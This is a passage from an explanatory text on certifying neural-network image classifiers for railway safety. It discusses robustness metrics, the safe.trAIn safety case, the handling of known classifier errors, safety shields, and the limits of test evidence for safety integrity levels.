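A network can have a high average score and still fail completely on some pictures. If the average overlap on 1,000 pictures with droplets is 0.90, the network may have scored 0.90 on every picture, or it may have scored 1.0 on 900 of them and lost the track completely on the other 100, scoring zero. A threshold on the average would not distinguish these cases, so an engineer should also limit the share of very bad results.

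The project used 20 metrics, four of them for robustness. Another metric, ECS, compares pairs of labelled data points by the distance between their inputs and the distance between their correct outputs. Pairs with similar inputs but very different outputs can reveal outliers or places where a small change in the input changes the correct output. ECS is useful for checking the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout a ball, but it can only find violations between recorded points.

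The example safety case had two levels. For the whole system, it followed EN 50129, with additions on AI and a new table of the steps needed in each development phase. For individual AI components, diagrams linked each goal to its evidence. The supporting documents included an architecture description, validation reports and a fact sheet for each metric. Meller and colleagues say that such a case has to work with more uncertainty than usual, and with "relative" rather than "absolute" evidence.

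Three German TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical systems, found the concept plausible and comprehensible, but had a reservation because the system was still a prototype. This result is encouraging but far from approval. The project had not aimed for a complete safety case, and the companies were partners in it, so their assessment was not fully independent.

Zeller and Schnitzer count robustness among the concerns for which adequate methods exist, and refer to robustness tests. They list four concerns that the project could not show to be under control:

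- the gap between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- the network's uncertainty, which the project did not address
- changes in the data after the system enters service

The favourable verdict on robustness seems too generous because it depends on the tests for known conditions. Those tests use images with simulated noise, rain and droplets, and Schnitzer and colleagues themselves say that engineers have to justify how well such images reflect real ones, which the project could not do.

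Schnitzer and colleagues propose the landscape partly because a statistically significant test would need an impractical number of samples. But they acknowledge that addressing all the concerns does not provide an estimate of the system's probability of causing harm, so an assessor who has to verify the 1% target still needs the same number of test encounters.

### When an engineer knows that certain inputs fail

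Testing and robustness analysis both produce specific inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Braband and Schäbe suggest that one could regard such an error as a systematic fault, since the network will repeat it. They ask whether a safety-critical system may enter service with known faults of this kind, whether engineers must exclude the failing inputs and nearby inputs, or whether they should require a validation without any errors.

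A ban on known errors rewards developers for testing less, because one who runs 100 tests is more likely to finish without finding an error than one who runs 30,000. It would also exclude nearly every image classifier if adversarial examples count as errors. Braband and Schäbe add that errors may still turn up during trial operation or in service. They conclude that operators will probably have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain rate of hazards.

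Errors that are rare and spread out are reasonable to tolerate, but a systematic fault may not be. Suppose a classifier always misreads the same one of 10,000 signals, and trains pass all the signals equally often. Its failure probability is 0.0001, which might meet the target. But a train that passes that signal twice a day encounters the fault 730 times a year, and the passengers on that line bear all the risk. An engineer should therefore find out where a known error recurs, as well as its average rate, before accepting it.

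Excluding the surroundings requires deciding how far they extend. A verifier can find a ball in which the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout, such as the one around picture C, the signal in low sun. Blocking only that ball would achieve little, because the next picture of the same scene could easily lie outside it. A rule such as "do not rely on the camera at this signal when the sun is low" addresses more of the cause, but it requires a sensor or timetable to identify when the rule applies, and a safe alternative for the train.

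Exclusions also undermine the statistics if an engineer chooses them after seeing the results. Suppose 30,000 tests reveal five errors and the engineer excludes a small region around each. The remaining tests are then error-free, however unreliable the classifier is. To claim the bound of 3/n, the engineer has to settle the exclusions before drawing a new test set.

The same applies if developers retrain the network on the failing pictures. The repaired network is a different classifier, so the old test results no longer describe it. Braband and Schäbe also require that validation data be kept out of training, so the pictures used for the repair cannot serve as tests again. In safe.trAIn, an automated process repeated the tests and updated the safety case after each change to a model. This saves work, but reusing the same test set would gradually make its results too optimistic.

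Another way to contain known errors is to check the network's answers against other information. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train in a shunting yard, with a "shield" that accepts signal detections only where a map shows a signal. Each combination of safeguards was tested in 500 simulations. The shield effectively removed false detections, but it could not add signals that the network had missed, so the train could still run past them. The likelihood of dangerous situations remained high. Adding a second safeguard, which checks a certificate for each detection, unexpectedly gave worse results than the shield alone.

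### How far test evidence reaches

Braband and Schäbe consider tests or operating experience sufficient only for low levels such as SIL 1. Their view fits functions that run continuously, for which even SIL 2 requires millions of failure-free hours. The limit is less strict for functions that act only occasionally, such as the safe.trAIn obstacle detection with its 300 encounters.

For higher levels, Braband and Schäbe expect an analytical proof. They argue from experience with computer architectures and data transmission that such a proof needs a good model of how the data arise. A local robustness certificate is also analytical, but it describes the network and not the data, so it cannot serve as this proof on its own. Braband and Schäbe suggest that a safety case might be easier to make for simpler methods whose structure is easier to explain, such as support vector machines, than for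 neural networks. In their list of minimum requirements, they include representative data, an unchanging operating environment and a period of trial operation, but not robustness.

Thomas and Conrad describe a similar limit from an engineering perspective. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small, precisely described parts and checking that each has enough training data and passes its own tests. They think these measures might bring a machine-learning component to the level of ordinary quality-managed software, or perhaps to an initial safety integrity level. Any further assurance has to come from the architecture, for example from combining the network with conventional algorithms, different networks or checks against maps.

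The safety integrity level (SIL) that the whole system needs is also unsettled. Thomas and Conrad cite objectives for automated driving functions that range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Comparison with human drivers does not settle the question. Simply assuming one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict targets, but a study they cite found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility.
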